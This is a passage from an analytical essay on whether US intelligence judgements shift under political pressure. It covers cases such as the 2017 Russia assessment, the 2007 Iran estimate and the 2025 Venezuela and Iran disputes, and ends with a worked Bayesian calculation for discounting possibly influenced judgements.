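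The analysts judged that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, wanted to undermine Americans' faith in their democracy, harm Hillary Clinton's candidacy and possible presidency, and help Trump win. They wrote that Putin had a clear preference for Trump and, in a separate sentence, that he had "aspired to help" Trump's chances when possible. The agencies' confidence differed only on that last sentence, in which the CIA and the FBI had high confidence and the NSA had moderate confidence. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), which attacks the assessment, also records this difference.

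ODNI contrasted the later judgement about Putin's aims with two earlier positions. In assessments from before the election, analysts saw neither the intent nor the ability to affect its outcome, and a briefing draft of 8 December 2016 reported no Russian effect on vote counts. But the draft does not conflict with the later judgement, because a country can try to sway voters without changing the count.

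#### How the grade came to differ

CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which Ratcliffe ordered in May 2025 from the agency's own analysts, gives the best account of the drafting. The main CIA drafters had less than a week to write and less than two days to agree the text with other agencies. Their first draft put all three Russian aims in a single finding. At the only coordination meeting, on 19 December, everyone accepted high confidence for the first two aims. The NSA and a few others objected to it for the third, because there were few sources, no corroboration and another possible explanation. The drafters then made the third aim a separate finding, and the NSA settled on moderate confidence.

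Grading the three aims separately was good practice, because a single grade would have hidden how weak the support was for the third, helping Trump. The main evidence for that aim was one CIA report that most participants first saw at that meeting, and a clause in it was so ambiguous that, in a senior officer's words, "five people read it five ways". The rest was the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and the reasoning that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton meant helping Trump.

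Whether this deserved high confidence depends partly on the definition. Under the National Intelligence Council's 2007 textbox, the nature of the issue was sufficient grounds, whereas the definition in the 2016 assessment referred to high-quality information from multiple sources. An analyst who found the two-person logic compelling could have defended "high" under the older wording, but would have struggled to defend it under the newer one.

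John Brennan, then the CIA director, did several things that could have tilted the result. One business day before the meeting, he told his staff that the agency heads had reached a "strong consensus" on the nature and intent of the interference. On 30 December, the two leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia urged him to delete the "aspired" judgement as weakly supported and unnecessary, but he kept it. Newspapers had already reported on 9 December, before work on the assessment began, that the agencies had reached this conclusion with high confidence.

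The NSA was under pressure too. Its director, Michael Rogers, complained that his analysts had not had enough time with the evidence. Clapper replied that the work was a "team sport", according to ODNI's *DNI Clapper to NSA Director Rogers*. The NSA still kept its lower grade. Some readers may suspect Brennan of serving one side, but Rogers could face a similar suspicion, because he had interviewed with Trump's transition team in November 2016 for the post of director of national intelligence. He told Senate investigators that this had no effect on his work. Neither suspicion is proof of bias, and the NSA's reasons for its grade were sound regardless of the interview.

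#### Three reviews of one sentence

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* endorsed the assessment in April 2020, when Republicans controlled the committee. Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee began drafting the House report in 2017 and completed the final version in September 2020. Gabbard released it on 23 July 2025, three weeks after Ratcliffe published the CIA's review.

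| Judgement | Senate committee, 2020 | House Republican staff, released 2025 | CIA review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia ran a campaign to influence the election | Upheld | Upheld | Upheld |
| Putin wanted to undermine faith in democracy and harm Clinton | Upheld | Did not challenge | Upheld, with high confidence |
| Putin preferred Trump | Upheld | Rejected as unsound | Not treated separately |
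| Putin aspired to help Trump win | Upheld, with both confidence levels justified | Rejected as unsound | Plausible, but deserving only moderate confidence |

The senators' staff reviewed the sources, interviewed those who had worked on the text, and reported that the disagreement over confidence was "reasonable, transparent, and openly debated". Every witness denied seeing any pressure to politicise the findings. Pillar had criticised the same method over Iraq. The CIA's reviewers heard the same denials from the drafters, but still judged that the agency heads' unusual involvement had probably influenced participants. They also learned that some managers who would normally have reviewed the paper had opted out because of the political atmosphere.

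The two reviews differ over the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. FBI leaders insisted on including it, over the objections of the CIA's analysts. The agency heads settled on a two-page annex to the most classified version, with a disclaimer that nobody had used the material to reach the conclusions. The Senate committee accepted the disclaimer. The CIA's reviewers pointed out that the main text referred readers to the annex in the fourth bullet supporting the "aspired" judgement, which made the dossier look like evidence. Both reviews are probably right, because the dossier could have misled readers even if it didn't influence the analysts.

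House staff concentrated on the sources. According to *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a post on emptywheel, a blog hostile to the House report, the report's first finding is that most of the assessment's judgements were sound, and the other seven are criticisms of the judgement about Trump. Staff considered three of the 15 sources behind that judgement substandard, including the intelligence report with the ambiguous clause, and said that the drafters had left out intelligence that contradicted it. They also argued that if Putin had wanted Trump to win, he would have released his most damaging material on Clinton before the vote.

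The CIA's reviewers, who worked for Ratcliffe, partly agreed with the House Republicans. They found that the drafters had omitted credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. But they did not question the quality of the disputed report, and after checking the raw intelligence they decided, unlike the House Republicans, that the drafters' reading of the clause fitted best.

According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025), House staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, but they could not search the agencies' wider reporting as the drafters had, and the FBI refused them interviews with working-level analysts. Their work is hard to compare with the Senate's because much of the Senate's evidence is still classified, as Herb and Lillis pointed out in *Gabbard releases more Russia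 documents to accuse Obama of 'manufacturing' intelligence*.

The officials who released the two 2025 reviews described them in much stronger terms than the reviewers had used. Gabbard said the House report showed that the Obama administration had manufactured an assessment it knew was false. Herb and Lillis found that neither document supports this, and the BBC's *Gabbard says declassified report 'exposes' Obama administration* found little in the House report to challenge the prevailing view that Russia had tried to help Trump. Ratcliffe publicly accused Brennan, Clapper and the FBI's director, James Comey, of manipulating intelligence, although his own analysts had called the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its method robust. In *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, DiResta (2025) accused him of encouraging the rewriting of history.

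The CIA review is fairly good evidence that "high" confidence was too high, but poor evidence of a plot. The reviewers answered to Ratcliffe, whose president had long rejected the judgement, so their decision to lower its confidence level could look like another move towards a leader's view. However, the NSA had chosen the same level for much the same reasons in December 2016, under Obama. The reviewers also defended the rest of the assessment, which their director did not want to hear.

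#### Whether it was true

Later evidence mostly supports the judgement. In July 2017 Trump's eldest son published a June 2016 email offering him damaging material on Clinton as part of the Russian government's support for his father. Special counsel Robert Mueller concluded in 2019 that the Russian government had expected to benefit from a Trump presidency and had worked to bring one about. When asked at a 2018 press conference whether he had wanted Trump to win and had told officials to help, Putin answered "Yes, I did", but then spoke only of wanting Trump to win. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) add that the agencies found in 2021 that Putin had also supported Trump in 2020, which is evidence of which candidate he preferred but not of what he did in 2016.

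None of this shows that the CIA and the FBI were right to claim high confidence. In December 2016 they had only one ambiguous report and a sensible inference. The House staff mostly considered only what the agencies knew then, which was a fair way to test the confidence level but a poor way to find out what Putin wanted. In September 2026 a Florida grand jury subpoenaed Brennan in an investigation of former officials, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). Analysts choosing between "moderate" and "high" confidence on a politically sensitive question now have reason to consider whether prosecutors might investigate them, as well as how good their sources are.

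### Sorting the cases by what moved

| Case | Likelihood | Confidence | Wording | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces, 1976–77 | Somewhat darker on Soviet aims | No standard levels | Dissent moved from footnotes into the text, then into two unattributed arguments | One-sided leaks to the press |
| Iraq, 2002 | Rose sharply, from "might have" to "has" | High on the judgements that proved most wrong | Public versions in Washington and London lost caveats, and the American one hid the source of the dissents | Both governments published shortly before votes or debates on war |
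| Russia, assessment of 2016–17 | No earlier formal judgement on Putin's aims | High at the CIA and FBI, moderate at the NSA | The authors split one finding in two | A public version before the change of president |
| Russia, reviews released in 2025 | Unchanged by the CIA's reviewers, rejected by House staff | The CIA's reviewers favoured moderate | Officials used much stronger words than the reviewers | Gabbard published a report that earlier directors had withheld |

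Iraq is the only case with a large, documented rise in likelihood, and the only one in which substantial new reporting had come in, much of it false. New evidence therefore clears a changed judgement of suspicion only if the evidence is good, and outsiders often can't tell whether it is until years later.

Each choice of confidence level and wording had a reasonable defence. Bush wanted a readable estimate, the British government wanted a clear dossier, and Brennan thought the evidence was good enough. In 1976 and 2002, the most useful warning was in the minority's text, which was not public at the time. The NSA's lower confidence level was public from the start, so anyone who read past the headline in January 2017 could have given the "aspired" judgement about as much weight as the CIA's reviewers did eight years later.

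## Cases in which judgements held, and what reviews and surveys of analysts show

American judgements moved towards what powerful people believed in the disputes over Soviet forces, Iraq and Russia, but in other disputes analysts kept conclusions their leaders disliked. Three of these are well documented, one from 2007 over Iran's nuclear weapons work and two from 2025, over a Venezuelan gang and over bomb damage in Iran. In both 2025 cases, senior officials lost their posts within about two months.

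### Iran's weapons programme, 2007

In May 2005 the US agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003. President George W. Bush, who was pressing other governments for sanctions at the time, called the opening sentence of the 2007 assessment "eye-popping". The National Intelligence Council printed the 2005 and 2007 judgements side by side.

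| Question | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What does Iran intend? | High confidence that it is "determined to develop nuclear weapons" | Moderate-to-high confidence that it is at least keeping the option open |
| Is weapons work under way? | No separate judgement in the comparison | High confidence that it stopped in autumn 2003 for at least several years, moderate confidence that it had not restarted by mid-2007 |
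| How soon could Iran succeed? | Moderate confidence that a weapon is "unlikely" before the early to middle 2010s | Moderate confidence that enough highly enriched uranium by late 2009 is "very unlikely", and that Iran "probably" could produce it between 2010 and 2015 |

The estimated timetable for an Iranian bomb hardly changed between 2005 and 2007. A footnote in the 2007 estimate limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and secret uranium work, which left out the declared enrichment plants that had prompted sanctions. Making enough enriched uranium was the slow part of building a bomb, so an official who worried about Iran in 2005 had almost as much reason to worry in 2007.

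*The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a case study sponsored by the CIA's history centre, gives the best account of why the judgement changed. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, received a nearly final draft in early June 2007, and its conclusions were essentially those of 2005. New intelligence had begun to arrive in the first half of the year, and Fingar stopped the process so that analysts could check it. They reassessed old reports against the new ones, tested whether Iran might have planted the new information, and wrote an annex of other explanations for it. The finished estimate had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. A separate staff that checked analytic standards then reviewed the text.

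Readers seldom get such a complete account of what changed. It depends heavily on Fingar, who was defending his own work, but Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, supports it. When officials complained to Hayden about the two analysts who led work on the estimate, he replied that he had kept both in his office for several afternoons, demanding proof, and that they had supplied it.

The agency heads decided on 27 November not to publish the main judgements, but Bush overruled them within days and the judgements came out on 3 December. Vice President Cheney explained the release by saying that everything leaks. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, feared that Congress would compare the secret text with the public 2005 judgement and accuse the White House of hiding the difference. Prompt publication is therefore weak evidence that a leader likes a conclusion.

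Critics faulted the analysts instead. Bush wondered whether they had overcorrected for Iraq, and hoped they had not been trying to influence policy. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that the published summary left out the evidence, so outsiders could not tell what had caused the reversal. That was a fair complaint in January 2008, and Treverton's study answers only part of it because the new intelligence is still secret. The agencies attributed the halt to international pressure, also with high confidence, but Henry Kissinger thought Iran's leaders might have feared the American army that had just overthrown Saddam Hussein next door.

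Senior intelligence officials repeated the main finding until at least early 2012, but they led the agencies that had produced it, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, is a better check. It concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that only some activities continued afterwards. This supports the main judgement. It also supports the caution of the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme.

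### The Venezuelan government and Tren de Aragua, 2025

On 15 March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. He declared that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. A National Intelligence Council memorandum dated 26 February had concluded that it was not.

The council's second memorandum, of 7 April, kept that conclusion. FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump’s Immigration Argument* quotes the judgement that the government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang. In the same judgement, the analysts wrote, without "probably", that the government was not directing the gang members' migration to the United States or what they did there, which was the legally important point.

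The agencies gave several reasons for doubting that the Venezuelan government directed the gang. The country's security forces had fought it since at least 2016. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) describes the gang's cells as small and loosely organised, which would make central control difficult. The agencies had also seen none of the coordination and funding they would expect to detect if the government were directing the gang.

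The last argument resembles Team B's about Soviet submarine tracking, but its reasoning is correct. Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis to the extent that analysts would expect to find it if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the agencies would have a 70 per cent chance of detecting government direction of the gang if it existed. They would then have a 30 per cent chance of seeing none if there were direction, and would almost certainly see none if there were not. Someone who first put the probability of direction at 50 per cent should lower it to about 23 per cent.

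#### The FBI's partial dissent

The FBI's analysts agreed with the main finding but added that "some" Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate and used them as proxies to destabilise countries including the United States. The Miami Herald reported that the bureau gave this view "medium confidence" in its own paper because its sources had limited access and corroboration was limited. According to Latin Times, citing The New York Times, the view rested on statements by seven detained migrants, some of whom may have had reasons to make things up. Most of the other agencies did not find such reports credible.

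An ODNI official told FactCheck.org that the FBI had better information because it investigates the gang inside the United States, while the other agencies had put little effort into it before Trump took office. The FBI was closer to the witnesses, but that can also be a weakness. *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that agencies tend to overvalue what they collect themselves.

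Both sides in the court case simplified the dissent. Government lawyers relied heavily on the FBI's paper in a federal appeals court but did not submit the council's memorandum, according to *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), filed by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented the detainees. The ACLU called the memorandum the "contrary assessment" of 17 other agencies, although the FBI had accepted its central judgement. Trump told a rally in April that the FBI had found that Venezuela's government "sent" the gangs to cause violence, which went further than what the FBI had written.

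#### The request to rethink

On 24 March, four days after The New York Times disclosed the first memorandum, Joe Kent asked Collins to "rethink" the assessment, according to emails described by the newspaper's reporters Savage, Barnes and Haberman. Kent wanted a new version by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

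CSIS considers an innocent explanation, that Kent wanted analysts to take account of new interviews with detained migrants. This is harder to accept because the FBI attributes its view in the memorandum to reporting "as of February 2024", a year before the first version, unless the year is a slip for 2025. Kent's defenders say he wanted to show more of what the agencies knew, and some of his points were about substance, such as his view that the text should state plainly that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela. But the reason he gave on 3 April was about who might use the document against whom, which has no bearing on whether the document was right.

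According to CSIS, Collins accepted some of Kent's edits, and Reuters found more "context and nuance" in the final version than in the original. Kent's request changed some of the emphasis but not the conclusion. Kent reportedly liked the final version and ordered it declassified. ODNI released the memorandum on 5 May, after a request from the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

#### The official explanation

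On 13 May Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff, Alexa Henning, wrote that the two "Biden holdovers" were fired "because they politicized intelligence" (Nextgov, *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body*, 2025). ODNI officials also mentioned whistleblower complaints that Collins had been "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda (Colorado Politics, *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council*, 2025). Gabbard's office gave no examples (Klepper, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*, 2025).

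An accurate judgement could undermine a president's agenda, and this one did, so that charge is different from getting the analysis wrong. New administrations often replace senior officials, and the complaints may contain more than ODNI has disclosed. Still, as Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, pointed out, the timing allowed other analysts to draw their own conclusion. The two officials who had kept the finding were out, while Kent, who had asked for the rewrite, was promoted. In July the Senate confirmed him to lead the National Counterterrorism Center by 52 votes to 44, according to the *Statement of Intelligence Vice Chairman Warner on Confirmation of Joe Kent* (2025) from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

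### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites, 2025

American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and Trump announced that they were completely destroyed. The next day the DIA issued an early report, soon leaked, which estimated that the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back only a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) of the Associated Press. Defense One's *US strike set back Iran's nuclear effort a few months* (2025) reported that the agency itself called this a preliminary, low-confidence assessment, made before anyone had examined the sites.

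The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", as Landay, Slattery and Ali reported, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the bombing had "obliterated" Iran's ability to create nuclear weapons. The CIA's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), issued on 25 June, cites new intelligence from a "historically reliable" source or method. A Pentagon spokesman gave another figure on 2 July.

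| Speaker | Claim | What the claim is about | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, 23 June | A few months | Time lost by the programme | Low |
| Ratcliffe, 25 June | "Severely damaged", with several key facilities needing years to rebuild | State of the known buildings | None stated |
| Hegseth, late June | "Obliterated" | Iran's ability to make a weapon | None stated |
| Pentagon spokesman, 2 July | One to two years | Time lost by the programme | None stated |

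The DIA and CIA positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Iran could need years to rebuild a plant but only months to resume work elsewhere, if it had saved enough uranium and equipment. The 2007 estimate judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use secret sites rather than its declared ones to make uranium for a weapon. Ratcliffe did not say how long Iran would need to build a bomb that way, and the DIA's finding could be right even if the bombed buildings were unusable.

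Hegseth also used the grade to argue against the report, telling reporters that it "was preliminary; it was low confidence", according to CNN coverage carried by KEYT. Both descriptions were correct, but neither showed that the estimate was too low. An analyst with a day's information could just as easily have overestimated the damage. The CIA had used the same grade five months earlier for its judgement on the origin of COVID-19. Anyone who accepted one of these judgements and dismissed the other because of its grade was choosing based on the conclusion.

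Low confidence meant different things in the two cases. Full damage assessments usually take weeks, as Just Security explained, but analysts wrote the DIA's in about a day. Satellite pictures, intercepted calls and inspectors' reports were still to come, so a reader in June 2025 should have expected the estimate to change soon. The CIA's judgement on COVID-19 came five years after the event, when hardly any new evidence was arriving. The two judgements differ in Friedman and Zeckhauser's third component, responsiveness to new information. The DIA's estimate was low-confidence because it was early, and the CIA's because the evidence was poor and likely to stay so.

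Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, on 22 August, two months after the report. Military Times (2025) learned of the dismissal from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon confirmed it in one sentence. The only reason reported was a "loss of confidence", according to Task & Purpose. Hegseth removed the head of the Navy Reserve and a senior special operations commander at the same time, and neither had written about Iran, so the report may not have been the cause, or not the only one. The DIA did not withdraw its estimate in June, but later estimates are meant to replace early ones, and the public has not seen how the agency's own figure developed.

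Later events have not settled who was closer to the truth. The United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign on 28 February 2026, and Trump's aims again included ensuring that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). That aim is hard to reconcile with the claim that the programme no longer existed, although a government might also attack to prevent a recovery. By August, experts thought that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still hold enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for up to ten bombs after further processing (Ynetnews, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). Surviving uranium supports the DIA's caution and counts against "obliterated", but it does not show whether the first attack set Iran back by months or years, and the new strikes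 have made that impossible to observe.

### The ombudsman's report of January 2021

Cases like these become known because someone disputed them. Official reviews can go into more depth, and the most relevant one also involves Ratcliffe, who was then director of national intelligence. On 6 January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the analytic ombudsman at ODNI, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on how the agencies had handled foreign threats to the 2020 election.

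Zulauf found distortion in work on both Russia and China. Russia analysts complained that managers delayed their papers or held them back because policymakers did not welcome them. China analysts hesitated to describe Chinese actions as interference, and some did not want their work to support Trump administration policies they disagreed with. Zulauf considered this a breach of the rule that analysis must be independent of political considerations. The two groups also used "influence" and "interference" differently, so a reader could not safely compare their conclusions.

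Each party could quote half of this. The Daily Caller News Foundation's account, for example, mentioned only the playing down of China. Ratcliffe also used the China half, writing in a letter of 7 January that China had sought to influence the election and that the majority view of the agencies understated this. The same day, the agencies delivered their classified assessment to the president and Congress. They judged with high confidence that China had considered trying to change the outcome but had not done so. The national intelligence officer for cyber issues dissented, judging with moderate confidence that China had taken at least some steps against Trump.

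So Ratcliffe had already overseen a judgement he disagreed with, and it did not change. He put his objection in a signed letter, the assessment included the minority view, and readers could compare all three positions when the declassified version came out in March 2021. The case shows that analysts under him have kept to an unwelcome conclusion on a question he cared about, though it doesn't show how he has behaved at the CIA.

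Zulauf's report shows that pressure from above and reluctance from below can occur in the same set of papers, but it is limited evidence of how common distortion is. The ombudsman investigated complaints about one subject in one unusually tense year, and complaints alone can't show what share of all assessments were distorted.

### Asking the analysts

ODNI has surveyed analysts in many agencies about objectivity, and one set of answers became public because of the dispute at US Central Command over the war against Islamic State. In a survey from August to October 2015, 40 per cent of the command's respondents said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year. More than half thought that the command's procedures and organisation hampered objective analysis. A task force of House Republicans published the figures in August 2016 and concluded that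 the command's leaders had described the war as going better than it was.

The Pentagon's inspector general investigated the same complaints and reported in early 2017. Investigators did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that anyone had falsified intelligence, but they confirmed that many analysts believed their leaders were distorting it. Both findings can be accurate. An analyst may reasonably feel that an editor who keeps softening a paper is distorting it, while the editor believes the softer version is better. An investigator looking for deliberate falsification would clear the editor, even though the analyst would still report distortion in a survey.

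The 40 per cent also describes only those who answered. If half the analysts had replied, the true share could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of the others had experienced such an attempt, to 70 per cent, if all of them had. Central Command was in an open dispute at the time, so its figure cannot represent the other agencies.

An older survey points to pressure inside the hierarchy. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the agency's analysts the results of a questionnaire from his task force on politicisation. More than half of those who replied thought that people forced papers to fit the presumed view of a more senior manager often enough to be of concern. Former colleagues had accused Gates himself of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union, so the result was awkward for him to publicise. However, even one serious incident a year could justify concern, so the survey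 doesn't show how often this happened.

Comparing cases can suggest causes, though not rates. Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* compares two of President Lyndon Johnson's disputes with the CIA over Vietnam. In 1964 the agency's estimators doubted that losing South Vietnam would quickly bring down its neighbours, the theory behind much of American policy, and Johnson ignored them. In 1967, while his officials were telling the public that the war was going well, the CIA's analysts believed that the enemy had many more fighters than the army's count showed. Under pressure, the agency accepted a lower figure. The president and the agency were the same in both disputes, but the pressure came when the administration had publicly committed itself to an answer. Two disputes are a small sample, and Rovner chose them, but the pattern fits June 2025, when Trump had announced total destruction before anyone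 had measured the damage.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate

A count of the known disputes would be almost meaningless as a measure of how often judgements change under pressure, because the public learns of a dispute mainly when somebody resists. If analysts notice what a new director thinks and choose a slightly softer word, no one sends an email or complains to the ombuds. If a director asks a hard question, hears a good answer and drops the subject, the exchange also leaves no trace outside the agency.

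Suppose a new leader disagrees with analysts on 80 judgements, and the public hears of half the open quarrels and none of the quiet cases.

| | Mostly quiet compliance | Mostly quiet independence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement moved without a quarrel | 60 | 0 |
| Judgement moved after a quarrel | 8 | 8 |
| Judgement held after a quarrel | 12 | 12 |
| Judgement held without a quarrel | 0 | 60 |
| Cases the public knows | 4 moved, 6 held | 4 moved, 6 held |
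| Share that moved, among known cases | 40% | 40% |
| Share that really moved | 85% | 10% |

The public record looks the same for an agency whose analysts nearly always give way as for one whose analysts hardly ever do.

Leaks make the record more lopsided. The New York Times revealed the first memorandum on Tren de Aragua, and CNN the damage estimate, because somebody was alarmed enough to talk. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July 2026 current and former officials described to The Washington Post a new assessment that American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. The assessment suggests that some analysts still write things the White House may not want to hear. But if analysts had slanted the same judgement to please the president, probably nobody would have had a reason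 to leak it.

Outsiders also rarely see earlier drafts, which makes it hard to tell why a judgement changed. The 2007 Iran estimate is persuasive as a case of new evidence because Fingar later described the draft of June that year. Without his account, outsiders would have seen only one high-confidence judgement replace another, and could have attributed the change to politics or courage as they preferred. Historians have such accounts for only a few famous papers. They also tend to study judgements that caused a scandal or turned out wrong, because commissions and committees investigate those.

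### Data that would give one

An outside reviewer with the right clearances could estimate a rate from material the agencies already hold. The reviewer would need a random sample of assessments updated across several changes of leadership, drawn from the full list and not from complaints. For each assessment, the reviewer would also need the successive drafts, the likelihood and confidence level in each, the dates of any new reporting, and a log of who asked for the update and how many times.

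People who had not seen the results would then record what the incoming leader had said in public beforehand, so that nobody could adjust the leader's recorded view to fit the outcome. Questions on which the leader had no known opinion would serve as a comparison, as would judgements on the same questions by agencies whose leadership had not changed.

If leaders' opinions made no difference, changed judgements should move towards those opinions about as often as away from them. In a sample of 200 changes, chance alone would usually produce between 86 and 114 moves towards the leader's view, so 130 would be hard to explain by chance. That still would not prove pressure, because a new director may sometimes be right, and good new evidence would then move analysts in the same direction. The reviewer would have to look separately at changes made without new reporting, such as the CIA's change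 of judgement on the origin of COVID-19.

Checking the judgements against later events would also help to separate the explanations. If judgements that moved towards leaders' views came true more often than the versions they replaced, the leaders were probably correcting mistakes, but if the revised judgements came true less often, the analysts had probably been right the first time.

A regular survey would be cheaper. ODNI could ask analysts the same questions anonymously every year, publish each agency's response rate, and include people who had recently left, since those with the most to report may be the most likely to leave. The survey could ask how many papers each person had worked on, and in how many of them somebody had changed the likelihood or the confidence level without giving an analytic reason. That would be more informative than asking whether distortion had ever occurred.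 The 2004 reform act already requires regular reviews of finished analysis, so reviewers could also compare drafts. Whoever ran the review would need protection from the director whose influence it measured, which the ODNI ombuds does not have.

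## How far to change your own estimate: a worked calculation

Nobody outside the agencies knows how often analysts give way to a new leader, but a reader can try several values for the chance that influence explains a particular judgement and see how much each one changes the estimate. All the probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the CIA or any other agency. The laboratory origin of COVID-19 is only a familiar example of a disputed hypothesis.

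### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1:1, 75 per cent is 3:1 and 20 per cent is 1:4. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 3:1 are a probability of 3/4.

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century clergyman, gives the odds after a piece of evidence arrives:

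new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA trials in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio and a computer updated the odds. In one of his examples, foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst thinks this is twice as probable if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so an analyst who had put the odds of war at 1:4 should now put them at 2:4, a rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

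Evidence can fit a hypothesis very well and still have a likelihood ratio close to one. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, reports on a CIA team that used Bayes' rule in the 1970s to track the risk of war in the Middle East. In his worked example, an Israeli minister says that the economy is one of "war and scarcity". The analyst puts the chance of the minister saying this at 99 per cent if Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days, and at 80 per cent if it is not. The ratio is 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so the estimated chance of an attack rises only from 10 to 12 per cent.

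Schweitzer also warns against giving anything a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so no evidence can change that estimate.

### An agency free of influence

Suppose again that an agency's analysts, left alone, favour a laboratory origin 60 per cent of the time if that is the truth and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. The agency must now publish one of two judgements, that a laboratory origin is "more likely" or that it is "less likely". As before, "more likely" has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a reader's estimate from 50 to 67 per cent.

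The figures 60 and 30 describe how well the analysts can tell the two cases apart from their evidence. A low-confidence grade is a reason to put the figures closer together. If they were 50 and 40, the ratio would be 1.25 and the estimate would rise only to 56 per cent.

### Allowing for influence

In this example, the leader favours a laboratory origin, and *q* is the chance that the announcement would follow the leader's view whatever the evidence. If *q* is 20 per cent, then in 100 cases where the laboratory is the true origin, the agency follows the leader in 20. In the other 80, the analysts decide freely and choose "more likely" 60 per cent of the time, which adds 48, for a total of 68 "more likely" announcements. In 100 cases where the laboratory is not the origin, the agency again follows the leader in 20, and the analysts choose "more likely" in 24 of the other 80, for a total of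 44. The likelihood ratio is 68/44.

| *q* | "More likely" if the laboratory is the origin | "More likely" if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 44% | About 1.55 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 65% | About 1.23 | 55% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

If *q* is the chance of influence, the ratio is (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.6) / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.3). Possible influence reduces the effect of the announcement but never reverses it, and even a 50% chance of influence leaves the reader's estimate slightly above where it started.

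Influence also limits how much the public could learn from even the best possible agency. If analysts always found the truth when left alone, but had a 50 per cent chance of following the leader, they would say "more likely" every time the hypothesis was true and half the time it was false. The ratio is 2, the same as for the fallible but independent agency.

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal investigations, uses the same calculation for a witness who may have invented evidence. It divides the chance of a false report by the chance of a true one and calls the result a kind of "lie factor". Here that factor equals *q*, although a judgement can follow a leader's view without anyone in the agency lying.

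*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a psychological model of how people respond to testimony, has separate terms for the direction of a source's bias, the strength of that bias and the source's expertise. In this calculation, the leader's known view gives the direction of the bias, *q* represents its strength, and the gap between 60 and 30 represents the analysts' expertise. A reader who keeps these separate is less likely to treat a suspicion about a director as a finding about the analysts' ability.

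#### Guessing *q* badly

An allowance for bias can be too small. In an exercise from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a news source receives a long series of signals, each with a three-in-four chance of pointing to the truth. The source always passes on signals for A but sometimes reports a signal for B as one for A. The reader is certain that the source misreports half of the B signals. If B is true and the source in fact misreports more than about 69 per cent of them, the reader will end up convinced of A, and further reports will strengthen the mistake. So when one director publishes a run of convenient judgements, a reader should revise *q* as well as the estimates.

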